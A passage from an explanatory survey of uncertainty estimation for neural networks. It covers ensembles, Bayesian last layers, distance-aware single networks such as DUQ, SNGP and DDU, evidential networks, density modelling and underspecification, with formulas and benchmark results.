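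When the true value was above 15, all the models gave answers near but never above the top of the training range, although nothing in the architecture imposed that limit. The uncertainty estimates of ensembles and variational networks rose, but far less than the errors did. Networks with the same architecture and training data can make similar mistakes, and their disagreement does not measure errors they share. Researchers later proved that ensemble disagreement can miss the epistemic uncertainty it is supposed to estimate.

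Dropout did worst. Caldeira and Nord used a version that learns how many units to drop, and it settled on a rate below 1 in 10,000. Almost every pass therefore used the same network, and the estimated epistemic uncertainty stayed close to zero for most inputs at any distance. When they instead moved the pendulum's length outside the training range and kept gravity within it, ensembles were best calibrated. On a scale where 0 is perfect calibration and 0.5 is the worst possible, ensembles scored 0.035 at the longest lengths, variational networks 0.067 and dropout 0.21.

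### A normal distribution over the last layer

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that averaging removes the certainty that a two-class ReLU classifier reaches far from its data. This holds even if only the last layer has a distribution over its weights.

The last layer multiplies the features φ by weights w to get the logit. Let w have a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. The logit then has

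mean m = μ·φ and variance v = φᵀΣφ

and MacKay's moderated output gives the probability σ(z), with z = m / √(1 + πv/8).

The size of m is at most ‖μ‖·‖φ‖. If λ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction, v is at least λ·‖φ‖². However large the features become, these two facts give

|z| ≤ ‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8)

As an input moves away from the training data, the mean of the logit grows in proportion to the distance, but so does its standard deviation. Their ratio levels off, so the confidence can't reach 100%. Kristiadi and colleagues prove a similar limit for a normal distribution over the weights of all the layers.

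This limit can still be very high. Suppose there is one feature, equal to the distance d from the origin, and its weight has mean 2 and variance 0.5. The logit then has mean 2d and variance 0.5d², and

z = 2d / √(1 + π·0.5d²/8), which tends to 2 / √(0.5π/8) ≈ 4.51

The confidence therefore keeps rising as d grows, from 86.2% at d = 1 toward a limit of about 98.9%. Someone who used low confidence as a warning would trust the most distant inputs most.

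A larger variance lowers the limit on confidence, but the limit does not depend on distance from the training data, so it also applies to familiar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the width of the prior to balance high probabilities for the right labels on familiar images against low confidence on images of random noise. They then tested on noise images multiplied by 100. On four pairs of classes that are hard to tell apart, ordinary networks had an average confidence of 98.8% to 100% on this noise, and a last-layer Laplace approximation lowered it to between 50.6% and 67.5%. This test favours the method, because the tuning also used random noise. Confidence on familiar images fell too, from 99.9% to 79.4% for the pair of digits. That is almost certainly too low, because even the old LeNet labels more than 99% of digits correctly.

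The proof does not cover more than two classes, and the experiments with ten classes gave mixed results. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method lowered the CIFAR-10 network's confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%, close to the 10% of an equal split, but the MNIST network's confidence stayed at 99.9%. A more detailed approximation over all the layers lowered the MNIST figure to 55.6%, but it took 151 seconds to make predictions for the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 1.7 seconds for the last-layer method and 1.2 for the ordinary network.

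### Variance that grows with the cube of distance

In their follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) removed the remaining overconfidence, which they traced to the finite number of ReLU units. Beyond the last bend in its function, a finite network can only continue in a straight line. Uncertainty in its weights covers the slope and height of that line, but not the possibility that the true function bends again further out.

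To allow for this, they add infinitely many imaginary ReLU units to the trained network, with bends spaced evenly from the origin outwards. Each has a random weight with mean zero, so together they add variance without changing the predicted logit. A unit that bends at c outputs d − c at distance d. The variance it adds is proportional to (d − c)², and summing over all the bends between 0 and d gives

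added variance = s × ∫ (d − c)² dc = s·d³/3

where s sets the strength. The standard deviation now grows like d^1.5 while the mean grows like d, so z shrinks towards zero and the confidence towards 50%. With s = 0.3, the example becomes:

| Distance d | One setting of the weights | Normal distribution over the weight | With the cubic term added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| 5 | 99.995% | 98.4% | 95.4% |
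| 10 | above 99.999% | 98.8% | 93.0% |
| 100 | above 99.999% | 98.9% | 72.8% |
| 1,000 | above 99.999% | 98.9% | 57.9% |
| 10,000 | above 99.999% | 98.9% | 52.5% |

The confidence still rises at first, and with this value of s it comes down only over a long distance. A larger s brings it down sooner but also affects familiar inputs more. Kristiadi and colleagues prove, using standard approximations for the average, that the confidence tends to 1/C for any number of classes C. The method needs no retraining, and it adds very little variance near the origin, where they centre the data.

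This repair addresses distance from the origin, but a photograph of an unfamiliar object may be no farther from the origin than the training photographs. They therefore added similar variance to the values in the hidden layers, where such a photograph may stand out more. The next table gives the share of unfamiliar images each method wrongly accepted at a cutoff that accepts 95% of familiar ones. Each figure is an average over five sets of unfamiliar images.

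| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 28.2% | 38.9% | 17.8% | 72.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 23.0% | 51.0% | 11.3% | 74.7% |
| Last-layer Laplace | 24.8% | 29.8% | 15.7% | 69.5% |
| With added variance, tuned on familiar images | 3.9% | 29.6% | 13.8% | 65.8% |
| With added variance, tuned on noise as well | 3.6% | 24.2% | 9.6% | 63.0% |

The extra variance helped on every data set, though 63% is a poor result for CIFAR-100. Tuning on noise also made calibration on familiar images slightly worse. The ensemble accepted more unfamiliar images than the ordinary network on both CIFAR sets, so its good calibration on corrupted photographs did not make it better at detecting new kinds of image.

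### Measures that stop changing

Without the cubic term, the uncertainty measures of a finite set of ReLU networks settle at fixed values as an input becomes more extreme. Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved this in *Know Your Limits* by multiplying a single number in the input by a growing factor, as if one of a patient's measurements became more and more extreme. As in the proof by Hein and colleagues, each network eventually enters its last linear region, and its softmax output settles at fixed probabilities. Any measure computed from these probabilities therefore settles too. The theorem covers the largest averaged probability, the variance between the networks' probabilities, the entropy of the average and the mutual-information measure, both for ensembles and for a fixed set of dropout passes.

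In a problem with two classes, suppose each of ten networks becomes certain of one class as an input moves away from the training data. If they split seven to three, the mutual information settles at 0.88 bits, close to its maximum of 1. If all ten choose the same class, it settles at zero, the same as for a very familiar input.

The theorem requires every logit in the last region to depend on the number being scaled. This condition fails when a boundary between classes runs parallel to the direction of scaling, but it held for about 94% of the points plotted in one of Ulmer and Cinà's examples. They conclude that these methods can't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, because a measure that settles at a high value can still serve as a warning. They acknowledge that a sufficiently varied ensemble could succeed. In their experiment on a small artificial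 data set, an ensemble trained to keep its members different had fewer large regions of constant uncertainty.

### Exact posteriors that are certain far away

*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) argues that even an exact posterior need not be uncertain where there are no data, so approximation may not explain all these failures. Suppose the prior allows only two functions, and they differ at every input. Once the data reveal which one is true, exact Bayesian inference leaves no uncertainty at any input, however far it is from the data.

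Gaussian processes, for which the posterior can be computed exactly, show how this depends on the prior. A function k(x, x′), the kernel, describes how strongly the prior ties the output at x to the output at x′. After one noise-free measurement at x, the variance at a new input x* is

k(x*, x*) − k(x*, x)² / k(x, x)

The first term is the prior variance, and the second is how much the measurement reduces it. With the kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), the prior variance is 1 everywhere and the measurement's effect fades with distance. The variance is 0.63 at a distance of 1, 0.98 at 2 and 0.9999 at 3. For a straight line through the origin with an unknown slope, the kernel is x·x′. A single measurement anywhere except the origin fixes the slope, so the variance is zero at every x*.

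D'Angelo and Henning found that the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network doesn't track distance from the data in this way, and that its prior variance depends on the input's distance from the origin. The posterior variance can't exceed the prior variance, so an input near the origin, such as an almost black image, can have low uncertainty even if nothing like it was in the training data. In a test on pairs of digits, the most uncertain familiar digit had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing. These extreme cases show that the uncertainties of the two groups overlap, but not how often. Ordinary-sized networks, sampled with the method Neal had used in 1992, gave similar patterns of uncertainty on small problems.

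A prior that is always uncertain far from the training data can make predictions less accurate. D'Angelo and Henning compared a prior with a distance-based kernel to one with a periodic kernel, using data from a periodic function. Outside the data, the distance-based kernel was uncertain, while the periodic kernel continued the wave with little uncertainty. The periodic kernel's squared error on held-out data was 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the distance-based kernel. The periodic kernel would be useless for flagging distant inputs, but someone who knows that the function is periodic has good reason to be confident about them. Whether that confidence is a fault depends on whether the function really is periodic, and data from inside the training region may not show whether it is.

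### Robots that ask for help

By 2026 researchers were using ensembles to decide when a robot should ask for help or for more training. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. It builds on work by Römer and colleagues, who used disagreement between at least two such networks to choose which demonstrations to collect next. Their method needed at least 22% fewer demonstrations than the alternatives Römer's group tested.

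Keller and colleagues asked whether the second network was necessary. They used the features of one trained network to compute a Gaussian-process variance with the distance-based kernel, so the variance is close to 1 for a situation unlike any demonstration. On LIBERO-10, a set of simulated household tasks, this method worked about as well as a two-network ensemble for predicting which tasks would fail and choosing new demonstrations, and it was up to about 50 times faster to compute. Two networks are the smallest possible ensemble, so the result doesn't show how the method compares with ensembles of five or ten.

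They also found that a score does well on the usual LIBERO-10 tests mainly by recognising which tasks the demonstrations cover. Within a single task, chance variation in the robot's movements hides much of the difference between easy and hard starting positions. When they deliberately altered the camera image, the instruction or the robot's recorded position, the single-network scores detected most of the changes at least as well as the ensemble.

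## 2020 to 2022: single networks that measure distance from their data

To avoid the extra computation of an ensemble, Keller and colleagues measured distance from the demonstrations in one network's features. Several groups had already built image classifiers on this idea between 2020 and 2022. Each classifier uses one fixed set of weights and computes a score for how far an input is from the training data. The main difficulty is that training can give unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones, which leaves no distance to measure.

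### How features collapse

Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) explain this difficulty with a small example in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. Each input is a pair of numbers (x1, x2), both drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of x1, apart from occasional random errors. The best possible classifier ignores x2, so a network may learn features that depend only on x1. If it does, the inputs (1, 1000) and (1, 0) have the same features, and no score computed from the features can tell them apart. The paper calls this feature collapse.

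Whether the network should flag (1, 1000) depends on what x2 measures. If x2 is a medical measurement, the network should flag a value a thousand standard deviations from the mean, but it should ignore that value if x2 is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet. The training data could be identical in both cases, so they can't determine which behavior is correct.

### DUQ: distance to a class centre

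Van Amersfoort and colleagues' method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), gives each class a centre and scores an input by its distance from that centre. The score for class c is

K_c = exp(−‖W_c·f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

where f(x) are the features, W_c is a matrix of trained weights, e_c is the centre, n is its number of coordinates, and σ controls how quickly the score falls. The network chooses the class with the highest score. With σ = 1 and an average squared difference of 0.1 per coordinate, the score is 0.95. With an average of 9, it is 0.01. The scores don't have to sum to one, so they can all be close to zero, which gives DUQ the signal for "no idea" that softmax lacks. Kramer's radial units worked in a similar way, but on raw sensor readings.

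Training raises the score for the right class and lowers the others. This does not prevent feature collapse, so DUQ adds a penalty to the loss:

λ × (‖gradient of K_1 + … + K_C with respect to the input‖² − 1)²

The penalty pushes the size of the gradient towards 1, so that the summed scores change with the input, but not too sharply. Penalizing only large gradients gave much worse results in a two-dimensional test. A constant function would satisfy that penalty, even though its output is the same for every input.

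Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe their explanation of why the penalty works as speculative. At each input, the penalty constrains only the direction in which the summed scores change fastest. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels can change in 3,072 independent directions, and the network could still be insensitive to changes in the other 3,071.

DUQ matched or beat ensembles at detecting unfamiliar images on two pairs of image collections, but it is hard to train on larger problems. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ reached reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet only after spectral normalization replaced the gradient penalty.

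### SNGP: features that preserve distance

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, ask what a classifier should answer where it has no data. They treat the problem as a game in which nature may choose the worst possible outcome. Suppose there are two classes and the loss is the squared error of the probabilities, summed over the classes. A prediction of 90% and 10% has a loss of 0.02 if the first class is right and 1.62 if the second is. A prediction of 50% and 50% has a loss of 0.5 either way, the smallest worst case. The best strategy over all inputs is then

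p(y | x) = P(x is familiar) × p_net(y | x) + P(x is unfamiliar) × 1/K

where K is the number of classes. Meinke and Hein's classifier of 2019 has the same form. The argument allows any relation at all outside the training data, so it does not apply to someone who knows, for instance, that the relation is periodic.

To use this strategy, a classifier needs a measure of how familiar an input is. Liu and colleagues want uncertainty to grow with distance from the training data, so they want the features h to satisfy

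L_1·‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L_2·‖x − x′‖

for any two inputs x and x′, with L_1 above zero. The lower limit rules out feature collapse, and the upper limit prevents a tiny change in the input from causing a huge change in the features.

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) relies on residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. Spectral normalization scales down the weights to limit how much each layer can stretch distances. If g can stretch distances by at most a factor c below 1, two inputs that enter a block d apart leave it between (1 − c)·d and (1 + c)·d apart. With c = 0.5, that is 0.5 to 1.5 times the original distance. After ten such blocks, the guaranteed range is about 0.001 to 58 times the original, so the guarantee is weak in deep networks, even if most distances change much less.

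SNGP then replaces the usual last layer with a Gaussian process that applies the distance-based kernel to the features, so its variance grows with distance from the training features. The exact calculation takes too much computation for large data sets, so Liu and colleagues approximate it with a layer of cosine functions with fixed random parameters, followed by trainable weights. They apply the Laplace approximation to these weights, much as in the last-layer method described earlier. Cosines stay between −1 and 1, so the logits can't grow without limit as they do in a ReLU classifier.

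A prediction can be uncertain because the input is far from the training data or close to the boundary between classes. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer paper on SNGP, recommends using both distances and notes that SNGP's averaged prediction already combines them.

### DDU: density in the space of features

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) asked in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* whether these special output layers were necessary. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual blocks and spectral normalization. After training, it fits one normal distribution per class to the features of the training images. The lower the combined density at a new image's features, the higher its epistemic score. The aleatoric score is the entropy of the softmax output.

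The table shows the AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five, entropy of the average | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |
| Ensemble of five, mutual information | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

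DDU used only one network but did about as well as the ensemble. DUQ did worse than the ordinary network on all three collections. Scores were much lower on ImageNet-O, a harder collection for networks trained on ImageNet. With one common architecture, DDU scored 0.59, compared with 0.55 for the mutual information of three networks and 0.51 for softmax entropy. With VGG-16, an architecture without residual blocks, DDU scored 0.52 and the ensemble scored 0.57.

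Mukhoti and colleagues also proved that the softmax entropy of a single network can rank inputs in the wrong order. Suppose an ensemble has the same total uncertainty for two inputs, but higher mutual information for one of them, meaning its members' predictions differ more. The average entropy of the members must then be lower for that input, so at least one member has lower entropy for it than for the other input. Someone who had trained only that member would wrongly trust its prediction more for the input with higher mutual information.

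DDU's separate density score helps when many familiar images are ambiguous. Mukhoti and colleagues used several methods to choose which digits to label from a pool of 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. With DDU's density score, the classifier reached 70% accuracy after 240 labels. With softmax entropy, it never got above about 50%, because ambiguous digits also have high entropy and labelling them improves the classifier little. DUQ has a similar weakness, since an ambiguous digit between two class centres can be far from both.

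### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

A score can help detect unfamiliar images without showing which answers are wrong. A classifier may label a blurred photograph of a horse correctly and mislabel a sharp one. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) tested how well these methods rank right answers above wrong ones, using corrupted photographs and a driving simulator in which the weather and time of day changed. The AUROC here is the chance that a random wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a random right one.

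| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Driving simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| Dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | did not train | did not train |

DDU did worst on all three tests, and in the simulator its density score was slightly worse than guessing. Postels and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that a density score responds to all the information in the features, including information that has nothing to do with whether the answer is right. SNGP instead computes its uncertainty from its predicted probabilities. Postels and colleagues write that SNGP was the only one of these methods to beat softmax entropy consistently, but in the simulator the two performed almost equally.

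This test uses only DDU's density score, although Mukhoti and colleagues intended the score to be used with softmax entropy. Still, anyone who used low density alone to choose which answers to check would often check the wrong ones.

Postels and colleagues also varied how strongly each method constrains its features. A stronger constraint clearly improved the ranking only for a method that trains the network to reconstruct its input from the features. For the methods that preserve distance, the link was weak or inconsistent. The researchers suspect that the usual pixel-by-pixel distance between images is a poor measure of their similarity.

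### A benchmark with known uncertainty

Both kinds of test measure epistemic uncertainty indirectly, because nobody knows its true value for a photograph. In August 2026, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) published *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, which compares methods on problems where the true value is known. They took the inputs from 13 real tables of data, on subjects such as wine and shellfish, and generated the outcomes from known priors over functions with known noise. They could therefore work out which functions remained plausible after training. Their main measure of epistemic uncertainty, for squared error, is

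posterior variance + (the model's prediction − the posterior mean)²

The variance reflects the uncertainty that the data don't resolve, and the squared difference adds the error from a poor model or poor training. In the two-weight model from the first section, with the prior used earlier, the query (0, 5) has a posterior mean of 0 and a variance of 25. A network that outputs 1.5 therefore has an epistemic uncertainty of 25 + 1.5² = 27.25.

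Wizgall and colleagues ranked the inputs by each method's estimate and compared each ranking with the true one, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The 17 methods scored between 0.16 and 0.69. A version of SNGP that also estimates noise scored 0.65, one of the best results. Another method that puts a Gaussian process on learned features, but without spectral normalization, scored 0.38.

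The two methods differ in other ways too, so Wizgall and colleagues added spectral normalization to eight other neural-network methods. The table shows how much the correlation changed. As a control, they tried a much stronger penalty on large weights.

| Method | Spectral normalization | Stronger weight penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| Laplace with a prior over functions | +0.11 | +0.05 |
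| Network that predicts its own error | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| Evidential network | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| Ensemble | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ensemble trained on random subsets | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Dropout | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Weights sampled along the training path | −0.08 | −0.02 |

Spectral normalization helped the four methods that estimate uncertainty from one network's features, but not those that measure disagreement. For all eight methods, it also made the features better at preserving distances between nearby inputs, while the weight penalty had almost no effect on this. The two Laplace methods gained more where distance preservation improved more, which supports the explanation by Liu and colleagues. The evidential network and the error predictor showed no such link, so something else must explain their gains. The tuning could also set the limit on how much a layer stretches distances well above 1.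 The argument about residual blocks guarantees no lower limit there, so the improvement doesn't depend on a strict guarantee.

These results come from tables with few columns and smooth relations, where distance between inputs is often meaningful. That may be why spectral normalization helped more clearly here than in Postels and colleagues' image tests.

Even on a simple table of data, distance alone was not enough to detect unfamiliar inputs. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines and tested whether their uncertainty was higher for red wines. SNGP reached an AUROC of 0.976, and a plain distance measure reached 0.982. They then selected an average of 134 red and 134 white wines that were equally far from the training data. The red wines still had unusual combinations of properties, and where the exact posterior was available, its variance was about 1.36 times as high for the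 red wines as for the white. On these wines, SNGP's AUROC fell to 0.547, while an ensemble reached 0.666. A classifier trained to tell red from white reached 0.954, so the measurements did contain enough information to distinguish them.

### Evidential networks

An evidential network is designed to output its epistemic uncertainty directly. For two classes, it can output two positive numbers, a and b, which define a distribution over the probability of the first class. The average of this distribution is a/(a + b), and a larger a + b makes it narrower. With a = b = 1, every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, as for the coin with an unknown bias. With a = b = 100, the distribution is concentrated near 50%, as for a coin known to be almost fair. A single network could therefore distinguish these two cases, even though the average probability is 50% in both.

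The training data, however, include labels but not the correct width for this distribution. One possible loss is −log of the average probability of the observed label. The wide and narrow distributions both give heads and tails an average probability of 50%, so both have a loss of 0.69 however the coin lands. Another possible loss averages −log(p) over the distribution, where p is the probability of the observed label. This loss is 1.00 for the wide distribution and 0.70 for the narrow one, so training favours the narrow one even if the network has seen very few examples.

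Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman proved in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) that minimising a loss on observed labels does not train a network to represent its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Designers can add a penalty that favours wide distributions, but then the width depends on the penalty they chose.

Evidential networks that predict quantities have a similar problem. Wizgall and colleagues explain it with a result that they credit to Jürgens and colleagues (2024). A common design predicts a total variance T and a positive number ν that splits it:

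aleatoric part = T·ν/(1 + ν) and epistemic part = T/(1 + ν)

If T is 10, then ν = 4 gives a noise part of 8 and an epistemic part of 2, while ν = 0.25 gives 2 and 8. The network can adjust its other outputs so that the predicted distribution of the outcome, and hence the main part of the loss, is the same in both cases. The usual extra penalty lowers ν most where errors are large, so noisy data raise the epistemic part even where there are plenty of examples. The evidential network was one of the two worst methods in this benchmark at estimating epistemic uncertainty.

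In November 2026, Hofman, Damke and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about images with *probly*, a software package for comparing uncertainty methods. They tested 23 methods on ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC for some of them, averaged separately over collections that resemble the training images ("near") and those that don't ("far"). The posterior network is an evidential method that sets the width of its distribution from the density of the features.

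| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Evidential network | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| Posterior network | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |
| DUQ | not tested | not tested | 0.857 | 0.902 |
| SNGP | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| Ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |

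Both evidential methods did worse than the ordinary network throughout, and the posterior network was the worst on ImageNet. A later version of it scored 0.22 on the far CIFAR-10 test, so it usually ranked unfamiliar images as more familiar than CIFAR-10's own test images. These results are consistent with the proof by Bengs and colleagues, but they don't show why the methods failed.

SNGP also did worse than the ordinary network in this test, although it was among the best in August. DDU did better than the ordinary network on far images but much worse on near ones from ImageNet. In his lecture notes of the same month, Valdenegro-Toro credits DUQ and DDU with high-quality epistemic uncertainty. These results support his claim only for DDU, and only on some kinds of image.

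### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li and colleagues extend their objection from softmax confidence to scores based on features. They argue that training does not require a classifier to learn what separates its own classes from ones it has never seen. They trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10 and then showed it dogs. The network can tell a cat from a truck by fur, ears or legs, which dogs also have, so it did not have to learn how cats differ from dogs.

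Each photograph's score was its distance from the nearest class average in feature space, scaled by how much the training features vary in each direction. This score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. DDU's density works in much the same way.

The distance score may have failed to use information that the features held. Li and colleagues tested this on four networks trained on ImageNet, with three collections of unfamiliar images. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images to separate the two groups. They call this classifier an oracle because a real detector would not have the unfamiliar examples. On the difficult collections, even the oracle could not separate the groups cleanly. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method based on these features. That is slightly too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might find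 differences that a linear one misses, but a detector without unfamiliar examples is unlikely to do better.

Li and colleagues also found that many directions in the space of features only added noise to the distance score. Keeping only the directions that worked best for a given collection of unfamiliar images raised the AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But the best directions for one collection made detection worse on others, so nobody can choose them without knowing which unfamiliar images will turn up.

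The experiments used standard networks rather than ones built to preserve distance, so they don't directly test DUQ, SNGP or DDU. Preserving distance should reduce the loss of information, but it also preserves differences that don't matter, such as the temperature on the distant planet. The score then has to distinguish these from the differences that matter.

### Modelling the inputs as well

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) propose in *Position* that a system should model the inputs as well as the answers. Their argument begins with a limit on ensembles. Suppose M networks have equal weight. For each label y, take −log of the highest probability that any member gives it, and let A be the average of these values, with each label weighted by its averaged probability. Then

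A ≤ entropy of the averaged prediction ≤ A + log M

Mutual information also cannot exceed log M, because identifying which of M equally likely members is right takes at most log₂ M bits. For five networks, this limit is 2.32 bits, while the entropy over ImageNet's 1,000 classes can reach 9.97 bits. Two inputs may therefore both reach the limit and get the same score, even if one is much less familiar than the other.

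The ceiling probably matters less in practice than Aldomà and colleagues suggest. An ensemble reaches it only when its members disagree completely, and an input that causes this already gets the highest possible score. With two classes, even two networks can reach the maximum of 1 bit. The more serious failure, which Aldomà and colleagues also describe, is when an input gets a low score because all the members are confident in the same wrong answer, as with the fox.

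They therefore want to combine the prediction with the density of the input:

p(x, y | D) = p(x | D) × p(y | x, D)

where D is the training data. Bishop's density check of 1994 rests on the same idea. To test it, Aldomà and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with house numbers, in a ratio of four to one, and gave them to an ensemble of five networks. They removed the most uncertain images according to various scores and measured the accuracy on the rest. Mutual information did worst, and the largest softmax probability did better. Multiplying that probability by the true input density improved the result substantially. But no deployed system knows the true density, so this shows only how much a perfect density model could add.

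Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) found that deep density models can rate unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones. Serrà and colleagues later found that such models tend to give simpler images a higher likelihood. Aldomà and colleagues cite both findings.

Even a perfect density model can rank a strange image too high. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where 0 is medium grey. The density is highest when every pixel is 0. In a typical image the squared pixel values add up to about 1,000, which makes its density lower by a factor of exp(500), or about 10^217. A rule that rejects low-density images would therefore accept a completely grey image, even though one would practically never occur among samples from this distribution.

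Ren and colleagues (2019) tried to correct for this by comparing the density with that of a second model, which captures the general background statistics of the data. Other methods, such as DDU, estimate density in a space of learned features, but the result then depends again on what information those features keep. Aldomà and colleagues accept that an accurate density model of complex images is infeasible with standard training, and call for approximations that measure degrees of unfamiliarity. They also concede that one cannot tell from the combined probability alone why it is low. A clear photograph of a rare object and an ambiguous photograph of a common one can get the same value, so a user has to look at the two factors separately to find the reason.

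## 2023: evidence that answers on unfamiliar inputs follow a pattern

People build density models and distance scores because they distrust a network's own output on unfamiliar inputs. In the two-weight model, that output was arbitrary because it depended on the starting weights. Large networks might behave the same way, or their answers might follow a pattern that a user could predict and plan for.

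### Fifty networks that differ only in their random seed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argued that much of how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs is arbitrary. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Incidental choices, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights, then determine which of these models a user gets.

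They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. It has two unknowns: the rate β at which an infected person passes on the disease, and the number of days D for which that person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow exponentially at the rate

β − 1/D

The early case counts therefore determine only this difference. The rate is 0.2 per day both with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and with β = 0.7 and D = 2. But the model predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair, and 4.5% with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

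They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The table shows the copies' accuracy on ordinary test photographs, on heavily corrupted ones, and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
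| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The networks varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly predicted accuracy on corrupted ones, so nobody could have used the usual test to pick out the better networks. In a medical example, two classifiers of retinal photographs had almost the same calibration on the four types of camera in their training data, but clearly different calibration on a fifth.

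These results show that the seed matters, but not that the answers are arbitrary. All the networks did far worse on pixelated images, losing about 56 points on average, and the seed changed the result by only a few points. The networks also shared many mistakes. On ObjectNet, two of them gave the same label to 49% of the images, although each was right on only about 26%, so they gave the same wrong label to at least 23%. Chance can't explain this many shared mistakes when there are so many labels to choose from.

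### Drift towards the best constant answer

Kang and colleagues proposed that as inputs become less familiar, a network's output tends to move towards the best answer it could give without seeing the input. They call this answer the optimal constant solution. It is the single output with the lowest average training loss, so it depends on the loss function. They tested three loss functions.

| Loss | What the network predicts | Best constant answer |
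|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, −log(p) of the right class | A probability for each class | The share of each class in the training labels |
| Squared error | The reward for each possible action | The average reward for each action |
| −log of a normal density | A mean and a spread | The mean and spread of all the training labels |

Networks trained with the third loss predicted a larger spread on unfamiliar inputs, as the hypothesis implies. This helps to rule out the simpler explanation that outputs merely shrink towards zero, which would also make a classifier with balanced classes approach its best constant.

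Kang and colleagues used eight datasets, with unfamiliar inputs that included sketches of ImageNet objects, blurred faces, skin photographs from another country and product reviews by new customers. To measure how unfamiliar each set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The OOD score is the average probability this classifier gives to the correct source for the unfamiliar inputs. It is 0.5 if the classifier cannot distinguish the two sets and 1 if it separates them perfectly. As the score rose, the networks' outputs moved closer to the best constant, for all three losses and for both convolutional networks and transformers.

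The evidence has some limits. In the classification tests, the right answer was always one of the known classes, so they don't cover inputs from a new class, such as a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. The OOD score can also be high for inputs that a network handles well. For example, a set of black dogs is easy to tell from a set of dogs of all colours, but a network trained on all colours should have no difficulty with black dogs. For the product reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection may itself have moved the average output closer to the constant.

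### Why features shrink and biases take over

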